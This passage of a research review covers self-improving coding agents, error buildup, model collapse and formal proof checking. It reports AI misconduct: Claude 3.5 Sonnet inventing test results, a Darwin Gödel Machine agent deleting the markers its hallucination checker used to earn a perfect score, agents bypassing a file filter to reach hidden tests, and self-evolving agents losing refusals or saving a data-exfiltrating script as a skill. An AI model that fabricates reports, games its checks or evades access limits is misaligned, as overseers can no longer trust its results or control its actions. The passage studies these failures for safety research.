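where x is progress through the milestones, a is a ceiling and b sets how quickly the agent approaches it. On this curve, the score an agent gains from new work shrinks by the same percentage over each equal stretch of progress. That is steady decay. But a score can't fall below zero, so it could decline smoothly while the number of faults behind it grew faster and faster. Their account of the snowball effect points that way, but they don't report a count of faults that would settle it.

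SlopCodeBench can't settle it either, because its runs last at most eight checkpoints and erosion can't exceed 1. Together, the experiments show that agents accumulate faults when they build on their own work and that these faults spoil later work. None shows the number of faults in a program growing at an accelerating rate.

### Do newer models decay more slowly?

In SlopCodeBench, whether newer models did better depends on the developer. Average erosion fell from 0.73 for GPT-5.2 Codex to 0.49 for GPT-5.5, but rose slightly from 0.70 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.76 for Opus 4.7. These averages measure how messy the code was, not how quickly it got worse. The milestone study's results are more encouraging. Claude Opus improved from 26% to 36% between versions 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's Codex models improved from 13% to 29% between 5.2 and 5.3, although Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better than Gemini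 3 Pro.

The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page lists no model newer than GPT-5.5, but two other studies include later ones. In *EvoWeb*, Nukrai, Alon and colleagues (2026) had 14 models build 32 web applications and extend each through a series of ten requests. After each follow-up request, an automated browser ran five tests: three of the new feature, one of whether it worked together with an earlier feature, and one of something the user had asked for before. The main score, which runs from 0 to 1, accounts for users who give up after a bad result. Claude Fable 5 scored highest at 0.69, followed by Kimi K3 at 0.68.

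The models had the most trouble getting new features to work with old ones. They did worse on requests that depended on more of the earlier features, and runtime errors became more frequent as requests accumulated. Better models have therefore not eliminated the problem. But the agents got no test results between requests, so they had little chance to learn what they had broken.

### Feedback that keeps code simple

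Regular measurements can stop the decline, although Orlanski and colleagues found that instructions at the start didn't. Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) tested such measurements in *Metrics-in-the-Loop* on 35 of the SlopCodeBench problems, with four models newer than GPT-5.5: GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Whenever an agent changed its code, a tool listed the changed functions with a CC above 6 and prompted the agent to simplify them. A comparison group received the same general instructions just as often, but no measurements.

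With only the general instructions, final erosion was between 0.43 and 0.70 for three of the models and 0.05 for Haiku. With the measurements, no model's average erosion exceeded 0.022 at any checkpoint. But newer models don't seem to write tidy code by default. The general instructions reduced erosion by at least 0.13 for every model, so without any messages those three models would have ended at about 0.56 or higher.

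Part of the improvement came from how erosion is measured, because an agent can lower it by splitting a long function into pieces without making the program any simpler. When Chapados and colleagues merged functions used only once back into the code that called them, just 8% to 18% of the difference in erosion remained for DeepSeek, GLM and Luna. But the total number of branches in these models' programs fell by 14% to 21%, so some of the simplification was real. As with any proxy score, an agent that works to lower erosion may drift away from what programmers want.

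The simpler code was no more correct. Averaged over the four models, the share of hidden tests passed at the end was 1.7 percentage points lower with feedback on both complexity and test coverage, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Chapados and colleagues expect simpler code to help in much larger programs that agents extend for much longer. They note that the models already passed nearly all the individual tests, which left little room for improvement. This is compatible with the original study's low strict rates, because a program can pass 95% of its tests and still fail the checkpoint.

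In a separate set of tasks, the study had agents rebuild Python libraries and used a filter on file paths to keep them away from hidden tests and finished code. The agents routinely bypassed the filter. On SlopCodeBench, the researchers enforced the separation through the operating system, which blocked every attempt.

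## Experiments in which AI systems change themselves

If an agent makes a mistake while modifying its own scaffold, memory or weights, its next change may be worse. Researchers could test this once language models became good enough at programming to modify the code that runs them.

An early example is the Self-Taught Optimizer, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues described in 2023. It begins with a short program called the improver, which takes a program, prompts a language model for better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. The researchers then ran the improver on its own code. The resulting improvers got better on average at improving other programs when the language model was GPT-4, but worse when it was the weaker GPT-3.5.

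### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine applies this idea to a complete coding agent. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proofs that Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine requires with programming tests. Their system starts with one simple agent, which can only run commands and edit files, and stores it in an archive. It then repeats this cycle:

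1. The system chooses a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few working children, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test attempts and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code. The result is a child.
4. The child attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest candidates attempt another 140.
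5. The system adds the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise, the system discards it.

The gate in step 5 admits a child to the archive even if it scores lower than its parent. The score affects only how likely the child is to become a parent itself.

The first agent could change a file only by overwriting all of it. One descendant wrote a tool that replaces a single passage and makes no change if that passage appears more than once. That agent's descendants inherited the tool and could use it to edit themselves.

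### How the archive limits the damage

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 cycles with Claude 3.5 Sonnet making the changes. On SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix real problems in open-source Python projects, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The scaffold that scored best on SWE-bench also raised the score of a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 19.0% to 59.5%, so the gains weren't specific to one model.

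These gains came despite frequent failures. In the SWE-bench run, only 51.3% of the new agents could still edit code. If a system kept every change, and each change had a 51.3% chance of leaving a working agent, the chance of ten working generations in a row would be about 1 in 800.

Zhang and colleagues ran versions with parts of the design removed to find out which ones mattered. The Polyglot scores below are for a subset of 50 tasks.

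| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot | New agents that could still edit code (SWE-bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| Always changes the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |
| Always changes the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% | not reported |
| First agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |

The version that always changed the latest working agent most closely resembles the process in the bug argument. It discarded modified agents that couldn't edit code, but had to build on those that were merely worse. Its final score was barely above the starting score on SWE-bench and no higher on Polyglot. Progress stalled, but the agent never became much worse than the original.

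With an archive, a bad change damages only one branch, and the system can return to any earlier agent. It can also keep an agent that scores lower than its parent, which a system that kept only improvements would discard. The best SWE-bench agent had two such ancestors.

The last row of the table is relevant to whether faults in the improver escalate. When the first agent made all the changes, 32.5% of the new agents worked, compared with 51.3% when improved agents made them. So the agents seem to have become better at changing themselves without breaking anything. Luck may explain part of the difference on SWE-bench, because Zhang and colleagues repeated only the full Polyglot experiment, which gave similar results each time.

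Like the shop's saved copies, the archive protects less against silent faults, because the system does not favor branches that lack them.

### Made-up test reports and a perfect score

Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes invented test results in very long conversations. In one log, it reported that six tests had passed in 0.001 seconds and explained what each had checked, but it had not run any tests. The benchmark used separate tests, so a made-up report couldn't directly raise an agent's score, but it could lead the agent to stop looking for a fault.

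In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to get the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix this problem. They had the scaffold add markers to the log whenever a tool actually ran. If the markers turned up in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool instead of using it. Scores ranged from 0 to 2, and an agent got a 2 if it used tools every time and never faked them. The researchers hid the code that calculated the score and told the agents not to change the markers.

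After 150 cycles, one agent had reached a score of 1.67 by reducing the problem. Another had reached a perfect 2.0 after two changes, one of which removed the markers the checker relied on, so the checker detected nothing even though the model could still invent results. Because the system favours high scorers as parents, it was more likely to choose this agent than a lower-scoring one that had made real progress and had the same number of children.

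In this small example, the agent damaged the gate by editing the evidence the checker relied on, although it couldn't edit the checker itself. Zhang and colleagues found that such cheating was more common when the agents could see the checking code.

### The 2026 successors

Later systems improve much faster. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parent agents by how well their descendants perform, because an agent with a mediocre score may still be a good starting point. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps this method and gives the agents better evidence about their failures. An agent can compare its attempts at two tasks to find a weakness that affects both, or compare its attempt at a task with one by an agent from another branch.

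The Mendel Gödel Machine, using a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, raised its score on 60 Polyglot tasks from 50.8% to 93.2% with only 24 self-changes. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9% with the same number of changes and tests. With a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the new scaffold solved 96.9% of the full benchmark.

Such gains don't always carry over to other tasks. The scaffold the Huxley-Gödel Machine developed on Polyglot scored 13.3% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming problems, compared with 16.7% for the original agent. The Mendel Gödel Machine's scaffold scored 26.7% on the same tasks.

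Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, found a similar pattern when they ran the Darwin Gödel Machine with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They used 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide its evolution, then tested it on two benchmarks it hadn't used:

| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
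| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

The drops on the other two benchmarks are too small to show real harm. But the agent gained 27 points on one set of programming tasks and none on two others, which suggests that it had mostly adapted to the tasks that guided it. With a different model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, the Darwin Gödel Machine gained six points on SWE-bench Verified but none on Polyglot.

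Ren and colleagues developed ELITE, a system in which an agent changes its own code without using benchmark scores as a guide. In each generation, the agent looks for weaknesses in the code, proposes seven improvements, and builds each in a separate copy. It then reads the seven programs, works out which improvements are compatible, and combines them in a new version. Simple automatic checks confirm that the new version starts, can call its tools, and has changed only permitted files.

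ELITE gained almost as much on SWE-bench Pro as the systems that used those tasks, and it gained more elsewhere. It also worked with a much stronger model and a different starting scaffold. With Claude Opus 5.5, ten rounds raised the scores on the three benchmarks from 71.7%, 70.0% and 72.0% to 83.3%, 78.0% and 78.0%. But when the researchers later tested the successive versions from one DeepSeek run, they found that two of the five accepted updates had made the agent worse. Both had passed the checks because the programs still ran correctly.

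### Recursa: a quick gain, then a plateau

In *Recursa*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested self-improvement on legal research. Recursa, built at Alibaba, changes only its instructions, its memory and its "skills", which are written procedures it loads when needed. The benchmark consists of a fictional law firm's 9,288 files and 250 questions, and an answer passes only if it meets every criterion on a detailed list.

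Recursa first writes a guide to the files. It then attempts 150 training questions, studies its failures and edits its skills. It keeps an edit only if the edit fixes failures without causing wrong answers on a sample of questions it had already answered correctly. After learning, for example, it looked for clauses titled "Exclusivity" when a question asked about "no-shop" agreements, which restrict the same thing.

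The researchers report that the share of correct answers on 100 unseen questions rose from 30% to 55% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and from 35% to 46% with Qwen3.8-Flash. The results for each round show that most of the gain came immediately:

| Stage | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 30% | 35% |
| After writing the guide | 33% | 34% |
| Round 1 | 48% | 46% |
| Round 2 | 55% | 43% |
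| Round 3 | 43% | 46% |
| Round 4 | 52% | 39% |
| Round 5 | 48% | 40% |

The reported 55% is the highest test score from five rounds, but a developer wouldn't know in advance which round would do best on the test. A developer who chose the version with the highest training score would have picked round 5, which scored 48% on the test, still a large improvement on 30%. With only 100 questions, a swing of several points between rounds could be chance, so the table is better evidence of a plateau than of a decline.

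One variant of Recursa did get worse at the questions it was practising on, even though it tested its edits. Recursa normally divides the training questions among several learners and merges their edits. When Zhu and colleagues used a single learner with the Qwen model, its success rate on the training questions fell from 35.3% before any learning to 30.0% after five rounds.

### Training on a model's own output

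None of these systems changes the model's weights, but a well-known argument that self-improvement must fail concerns models trained on text from earlier models. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that such a series gets steadily worse, which they called model collapse. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. When they gave the ninth generation a passage about medieval architecture, it continued with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

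Rare things disappear first. Suppose a word makes up one in every 1,000 words of a model's output, and the next model learns only from a sample of 1,000 words. The sample has a 37% chance of missing the word, and if it does, the loss is permanent, as with Muller's ratchet.

But the worst results came from discarding the original text. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of it in each generation, the decline was small. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, responding in 2024 to an earlier version of this work, compared replacing the old data with adding to it. In a simple statistical model, replacing the data each time makes the error grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so after 100 rounds it is 100 times the first-round error. If each generation instead trains on the real data and all the generated data so far, the multiplier after n rounds is at most

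1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

This sum never exceeds 1.65, however many rounds there are. They also found that keeping the old data prevented collapse in language models.

AI companies now train their models on large amounts of AI-generated text, code and worked solutions, and the models have kept improving. Developers mix this material with human data and filter out bad examples, for instance by running generated code to see if it works. A model can therefore learn from its own output without collapsing, though model collapse is a danger when it trains without real data or a good filter.

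A filter can still miss changes in behaviour that it doesn't check. In Absolute-Zero, one model writes programming problems and learns by solving them. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested four Qwen2.5-based models trained this way and found that all four had become less safe. When they repeated the training for 200 steps and tested safety every ten steps, it declined gradually. The training data contained nothing explicitly harmful.

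### Misevolution by four routes

Shao and colleagues call self-improvement that leads to unintended and possibly harmful behaviour "misevolution". They looked for it in four kinds of change: to an agent's model weights, memory, tools and workflow (the order in which it carries out its steps). Three of the experiments compared an agent before and after it had changed itself. The figure for changes to the weights comes from *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026).

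| Route | Agent | Measure | Before | After | With a simple remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | SEAgent, which operates a computer | Unsafe actions completed | 39.5% | 55.3% | not reported |
| Memory | SE-Agent, which writes code | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | AFlow, which writes code | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

SEAgent trained itself on tasks chosen to suit its current abilities. Before training, it avoided phishing websites and refused some harmful instructions, but afterwards it did neither. Shao and colleagues gave models trained with Absolute-Zero a short period of extra safety training. This raised the share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original level.

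The largest drop in refusal rate came from memory alone. SE-Agent, running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, spent three rounds solving ordinary programming problems and writing down strategies that worked. The researchers then gave it access to those notes and asked it for malicious software. Its refusal rate fell by 45 percentage points, and the share of requests it successfully carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its notes as references and make its own decisions reversed only part of the change.

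Agents can also learn the wrong lesson from success. In another experiment, the researchers wrote memories in which a certain action had earned good ratings, then gave the agent a case where that action was inappropriate. One medical agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro all chose harmful actions in more than 60% of the cases, but no model did so without the memories. Because the cases were designed to mislead, the percentages don't predict how often this would happen in ordinary use.

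They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service with a Qwen2.5 model. The agent's behaviour was stable until about round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe, so a developer who had watched the first 50 rounds would have had little warning. The change came just after the agent granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings.

Shao and colleagues report in the paper's introduction that agents made and reused tools with possible vulnerabilities in over 76% of cases, but the detailed results are lower. Across eight models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the second of two related tasks ended unsafely 65.5% of the time on average, with a high of 76.0% for GPT-4o. Only about half of these failures involved a flawed tool. In the rest, the agent used a sound tool carelessly. For example, an agent might write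 a tool that unpacks files and later use it on an archive built to overwrite system files. Shao and colleagues suggest scanning new tools for vulnerabilities and checking them again before each reuse, but didn't test this.

The same agents were also poor at judging other people's tools. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular open-source projects, and the best model refused only 7.3% of the copies. When instructed to check for safety first, it refused 69.0%.

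AFlow's result is unusually easy to explain. After 20 rounds of optimisation for programming tests, its workflow made three attempts at each task and chose the best one. This is sensible for ordinary programming. But if one attempt contained working malicious code and another only a harmless imitation, the selection step tended to select the malicious code because it was the more complete answer. The combination of steps amplified the harm even though no single step was faulty.

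### Do newer models have the same problem?

Most of the models in those experiments date from 2024 or 2025. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar and finances. Each assistant could rewrite its instructions, memory procedures or tools after ordinary tasks, and the researchers compared it with an otherwise identical assistant that couldn't.

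The assistants that changed themselves completed 47.2% of later tasks, compared with 35.7% for their twins. They also broke safety rules in 43.9% of the tests, while the twins never did. The safety comparison exaggerates the difference because the researchers had searched for tests that the twins would pass and the changed assistants would fail. Across all 3,435 task versions the researchers tried during the search, the changed assistants failed 32% of the time and their twins 24%. Only the changed assistant failed in 514 cases, but only the twin failed in 242, so self-change sometimes made behaviour safer.

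Many of the failures came from applying a useful habit too widely. One assistant made a tool that hid private details only when asked, which saved effort on the original task but leaked information on later ones. A monitor that read Kimi's written reasoning caught 56 of 79 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It worked less well when the fault was in a tool, because the assistant's reasoning could be harmless even when the tool it called did something unsafe.

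*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would save harmful procedures as skills. Unlike *SEABench*, where nobody tried to corrupt the assistants, it mixed malicious tasks with ordinary ones. All 21 combinations of agents and learning methods saved harmful procedures, and 15 repeated the harm in a new session that contained only innocent requests. In one example, a user has the agent write a script that sends private settings files to an outside address, and the agent saves it as the team's standard procedure. A later user who asks for the standard scripts gets that script too.

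Checking each skill when the agent writes it, and again when the agent reuses it, reduced harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%. The checker could only delete or narrow parts of a skill, so it couldn't add new faults. Mao and colleagues found that removing unsafe steps sometimes removed useful ones too, and developed a second version that tests a repaired skill on harmless tasks before accepting it.

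*A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* reports that experience from harmless tasks alone can make agents more likely to carry out dangerous requests later. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) studied such agents with frozen weights, so any change in their behaviour came from stored experience.

### Breakdown, stalling or hidden damage?

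ELITE came closest to a real breakdown when Ren and colleagues removed its automatic checks. After evolving without them, it averaged 52.0% across the three benchmarks, compared with 62.7% for the starting agent and 76.1% for ELITE with its checks. This supports the claim in the bug argument that unchecked self-change destroys ability. But the missing checks were basic and needed few resources, and with them restored, ELITE improved greatly instead of declining. No system in these experiments collapsed while it had both working checks and a way to reject bad versions.

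Some systems stopped improving, including Recursa after one or two rounds and the Darwin Gödel Machine when run without its archive. Neither case shows that bugs caused the stall. Recursa may have already learned most of what it could from its training questions.

Hidden damage was the most consistent problem. Agents became better at the tasks that guided their changes while their safety declined. A gate that tests only ability won't detect that decline. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) makes the same point about methods that protect old skills, since an agent can keep all its old skills and still lose its safety constraints.

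These experiments can't show what would happen over thousands of generations, since the longest ran for 150 cycles or 200 training steps. They also kept the final tests out of the agents' reach, so faults had little chance to spread into those tests. Newer designs give up some of that protection. Ren and colleagues describe Hyperagents, which puts the agent and the process that improves it into one program that the system can edit, and the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which changes its evaluation criteria as it runs.

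## What computer-checked proof achieves in practice

The self-improving agent ELITE accepted two updates that made it worse, because its automatic checks confirmed only that the new code ran. Requiring a formal proof before accepting an update could rule out a fault for every possible input. Sceptics doubt that this would work for a fast-changing AI, and they make three separate claims: that verification is impossible, that it is too slow, and that it covers the wrong thing.

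### How a proof checker works

A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Suppose someone wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers, a and b, is even. In outline, the steps are:

1. a = 2j and b = 2k for some whole numbers j and k, by the definition of "even".
2. a + b = 2j + 2k, by substitution.
3. a + b = 2(j + k), by the distributive law.
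4. So a + b is even, by the definition again.

If step 3 had 2(j × k) instead, the checker would reject the proof, because the distributive law doesn't give that result. The checker works mechanically, comparing each line with the rule cited for it.

Lean is a large program, but a small part of it, the kernel, does the final checking. The rest of Lean turns what people write into fully detailed steps. Because the kernel checks every step, bugs in the rest of Lean can't make a false theorem pass as long as the kernel works. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), describes the part that builds these steps as "untrusted by design" in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*.

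The proof's author needn't be trustworthy either, so a gate on self-improvement could accept a proof from an AI that nobody trusts, including one more capable than its overseers. The gate does have to check for loopholes. Lean lets authors write "sorry" in place of a missing proof or add an axiom that assumes the conclusion, but a program can detect both.

### seL4

The best-known verified program is seL4, the core of an operating system, which controls what other programs can do with the computer's memory and processor. According to the research group Trustworthy Systems, seL4 has 8,700 lines of C code and 600 lines of assembly, a language close to the processor's own instructions. The group verified 7,500 lines of the C code. People wrote the 200,000-line proof by hand, and the proof checker Isabelle checked it. The project took about 25 person-years, or one person-year for every 300 verified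 lines, though this includes the design and much new research.

The original proof, from 2009, shows that the C code always behaves as its abstract specification requires. This rules out whole classes of bugs, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. Later proofs extend to the binary code on some types of processor, where a fault in the compiler (the program that translates C into binary code) therefore can't undermine the result. Later proofs also show that the specification implies certain security properties. Proofcraft (2026), a company that extends the proofs, reported in August that it had completed a proof of confidentiality for the AArch64 processor family. On those processors, a program running on seL4 can't learn information it isn't authorised to see.

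These results depend on assumptions. The original proof assumes that the hardware, the assembly code and the code that starts the machine are correct. According to the project's website, users may also expect things of seL4 that its proved properties don't capture. For example, the original model wasn't precise enough to rule out every hidden channel through which one program might signal to another.

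### CompCert and random testing

A separate experiment tested whether proof makes software more reliable than ordinary engineering does. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah published tests they had run with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They translated each program with several compilers and ran the translated versions. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake.

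Csmith, a tool that tests compilers with randomly generated C programs, found more than 325 previously unknown bugs over three years. Every compiler it tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. One of them was CompCert, most of which its developers had proved correct. Csmith found some faults in the unverified parts, but after about six years of computing time it had found no case in which the verified parts translated a program wrongly. All the other compilers had bugs in the corresponding parts.

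One of CompCert's faults came from its formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The compiler could therefore produce instructions that the processor could not represent, even though the proof was valid.

seL4 and CompCert refute the claim that verification is impossible, at least in its general form. Despite Rice's theorem, engineers can prove things about the one program they are about to run, and they can design it to make the proof easier.

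### AI-written proofs in mathematics

In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026), written by the creator of an independent proof checker, recounts how mathematicians rushed to recheck the proof with it. A proof's length is no longer an obstacle in itself. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, describes Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which runs to 13 million lines. The blogger's own computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores.

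In October, OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics manuscripts, about 45% of them with Lean code. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two had borrowed. This is a small example of later work inheriting a fault. None of the three had Lean code, but that is only weak evidence for the value of checking, because the original error was in a single manuscript and more than half of the 722 had no Lean code.

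Lean code also doesn't always prove what readers assume. Xena counts 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code and finds that in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary, and OpenAI hadn't claimed that it proved more.

The written argument can also differ from the checked one. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the prose and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. They found that the two don't correspond, so checking the Lean proof doesn't verify the prose. This is a serious problem for a mathematician who wants to learn from the prose, but it matters less for a software gate, which needs only a valid proof of the right statement.

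### AI-written proofs about software

In early 2026, a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved the converted code correct. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, quotes the reaction that this "was not expected to be possible yet". Several larger results followed within the year.

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) tested an AI system called Aria on Iris, a library for reasoning about programs that do several things at once. The researchers deleted the proofs of 4,257 lemmas (intermediate theorems) and asked Aria, which runs on Claude Opus 4.7, to write new ones. Whenever the proof checker rejected an attempt, Aria received the error message and tried again. It proved all 4,257 in about 380 hours of model time, 79% of them on the first attempt. Earlier AI systems had proved 12% to 48% of the theorems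 in mostly easier collections.

The original proofs are public, so the model might have memorized some of them. But apart from trivial cases, Aria's proofs differed from the published ones, and it also proved all 72 lemmas in a set with no existing Lean proofs. A bigger qualification is that people had already written every statement and divided the work into lemmas.

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) removes some of that help. It gave agents 43 software projects with specifications but no code, and 90 minutes to write each program and prove that it met every specification. The best agent, running on GPT-5.5, finished 27 projects and proved 87.3% of the individual specifications. Its failures clustered in the hardest projects, where many specifications depended on the same missing insight. If the failures had been random, the agent would almost never have finished a whole project, because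 there were about 63 specifications per project.

In five cases, agents replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler one that was easier to verify but less efficient. That tradeoff could be sensible for a payment system, but a company racing to build a faster AI might be less willing to make it.

Costs have also fallen. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and verified under a person's general direction. Three of the components together took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in model fees. One of them, an encryption scheme called FrodoKEM, took roughly six hours of supervision, whereas a junior developer had needed about six weeks to produce something comparable. Philipp estimates that supervision cost 20 to 40 times less than verification by hand, but this rests on a single comparison. Most of the components have also been proved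 only to be free of runtime errors, such as reading outside a block of memory, and not to compute the right answer.

*RAIN* (2026), another AI system for proofs about software, achieved success rates above 90% on several benchmarks, at a lower cost per proof than general-purpose coding agents. AI companies have also gone beyond benchmarks and verified software that people use. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). In November, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) announced over three million lines of Lean proof for the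 core cryptography of the messaging app Signal, down to the machine instructions.

The line counts exaggerate the difference from seL4's 200,000 lines, because AI-written proofs tend to be wordier than human ones. Even so, hardly anyone could have taken on such projects when experts had to write every proof by hand.

### Can checking keep up with fast AI-written change?

Checking a finished proof takes little time. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that one new checker can check Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, with 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds. Some collections already exceed 50 million lines, and the current method of running independent checkers doesn't scale to that size. Lean's developers are working on checkers that reprocess only what has changed.

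Writing new proofs takes longer. Suppose a self-improving system makes 100 changes a day, and each change breaks the proofs of ten lemmas. Aria needed an average of 321 seconds per lemma, so repairing 1,000 lemmas would take about 89 hours of model time. Four copies working in parallel could do that within a day. Some changes would take much longer to verify than others, because Aria's hardest Iris lemma took 4.7 hours. The *Vero* results also suggest that agents would fail to prove some changes correct. A strict gate would reject those changes, which would slow self-improvement without letting faults through.

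Human review is harder to speed up. If half of those 100 daily changes also altered a specification, and an expert needed an hour to review each alteration, the developer would need more than six full-time experts. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who write for a company that sells verification, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has already moved from writing proofs to writing specifications and choosing assumptions.

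Something similar has happened in mathematics, where an AI system built by the company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of a large part of algebra. To confirm that the Lean statement is the right one, a person would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena reports that its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions.

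It was reasonable to call verification too slow when 300 lines of code took a person-year to verify. That is no longer true for much ordinary software, although the parts of the process that need human judgement are still too slow.

### Bugs in the checker

A gate based on proof fails if the checker has a bug. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted it, and so did a week-old version of an independent checker called nanoda. The disproof was wrong. It exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel, and it passed nanoda because of an unrelated bug that nanoda's developers had just fixed.

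The developers prepared a fix for the kernel within an hour of receiving a minimal example. An AI specialised in cybersecurity then helped them find more mistakes in the kernel. De Moura reports that nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of the newly discovered mistakes. Two days before his account was published, Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) had questioned the value of independent checkers, because its author knew of no case in which one had caught an error that the main kernel had missed.

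Breitner went further and had Claude write a new checker, con-leche, together with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. Lean's official kernel checked that proof. This is a rare real example of AI improving a gate, where the new gate had to pass the old one. The proof assumes that a version of set theory is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem makes some assumption of this kind unavoidable.

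Bugs in the software that runs con-leche could still cause errors, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. A false proof would now have to pass both versions. Breitner has not yet seen an AI try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked. If that changed, a developer could run several checkers and reject any proof on which they disagreed.

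### A correct proof of the wrong specification

A sound checker doesn't help if the specification is wrong. Suppose the shop from the earlier example wants a verified gate that prevents regressions. Its program can edit both its sorting routine and its test suite, so each version comes with its own tests. The developer writes this specification:

*The gate accepts a new version only if, for every test in the new version's suite, the new version passes if the old version did.*

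The program now proposes the faulty routine that loses payments with identical timestamps. It has also deleted the test that would have exposed the problem.

| Test | Old version | New version | In the new suite? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments come out in order of time | Pass | Pass | Yes |
| A list of 10,000 payments takes under a second | Pass | Pass | Yes |
| Two payments with equal time stamps both survive | Pass | Fail | No |

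The gate checks the tests in the new suite one at a time and rejects the new version if it fails a test that the old version passes. It accepts a version only after checking every test and finding no such failure, so the proof that it meets the specification is short. Lean would confirm the proof, and the gate would still install the faulty routine.

The developer should have written "the old version's suite". The gate doesn't meet that specification, so no valid proof could exist, and a failed attempt at a proof would have revealed the mistake. Under the wrong specification, even a version with no tests passes the gate.

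Mistakes that make a specification too strict are easier to notice. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Xena gives a Lean version that accidentally allows zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, that version is false, and any attempt to prove it would fail. Ye and colleagues likewise let agents prove that a specification was impossible to meet, and found errors in specifications that people had already reviewed. Failed proofs don't expose a specification that is too weak, because it is easier to prove than the right one.

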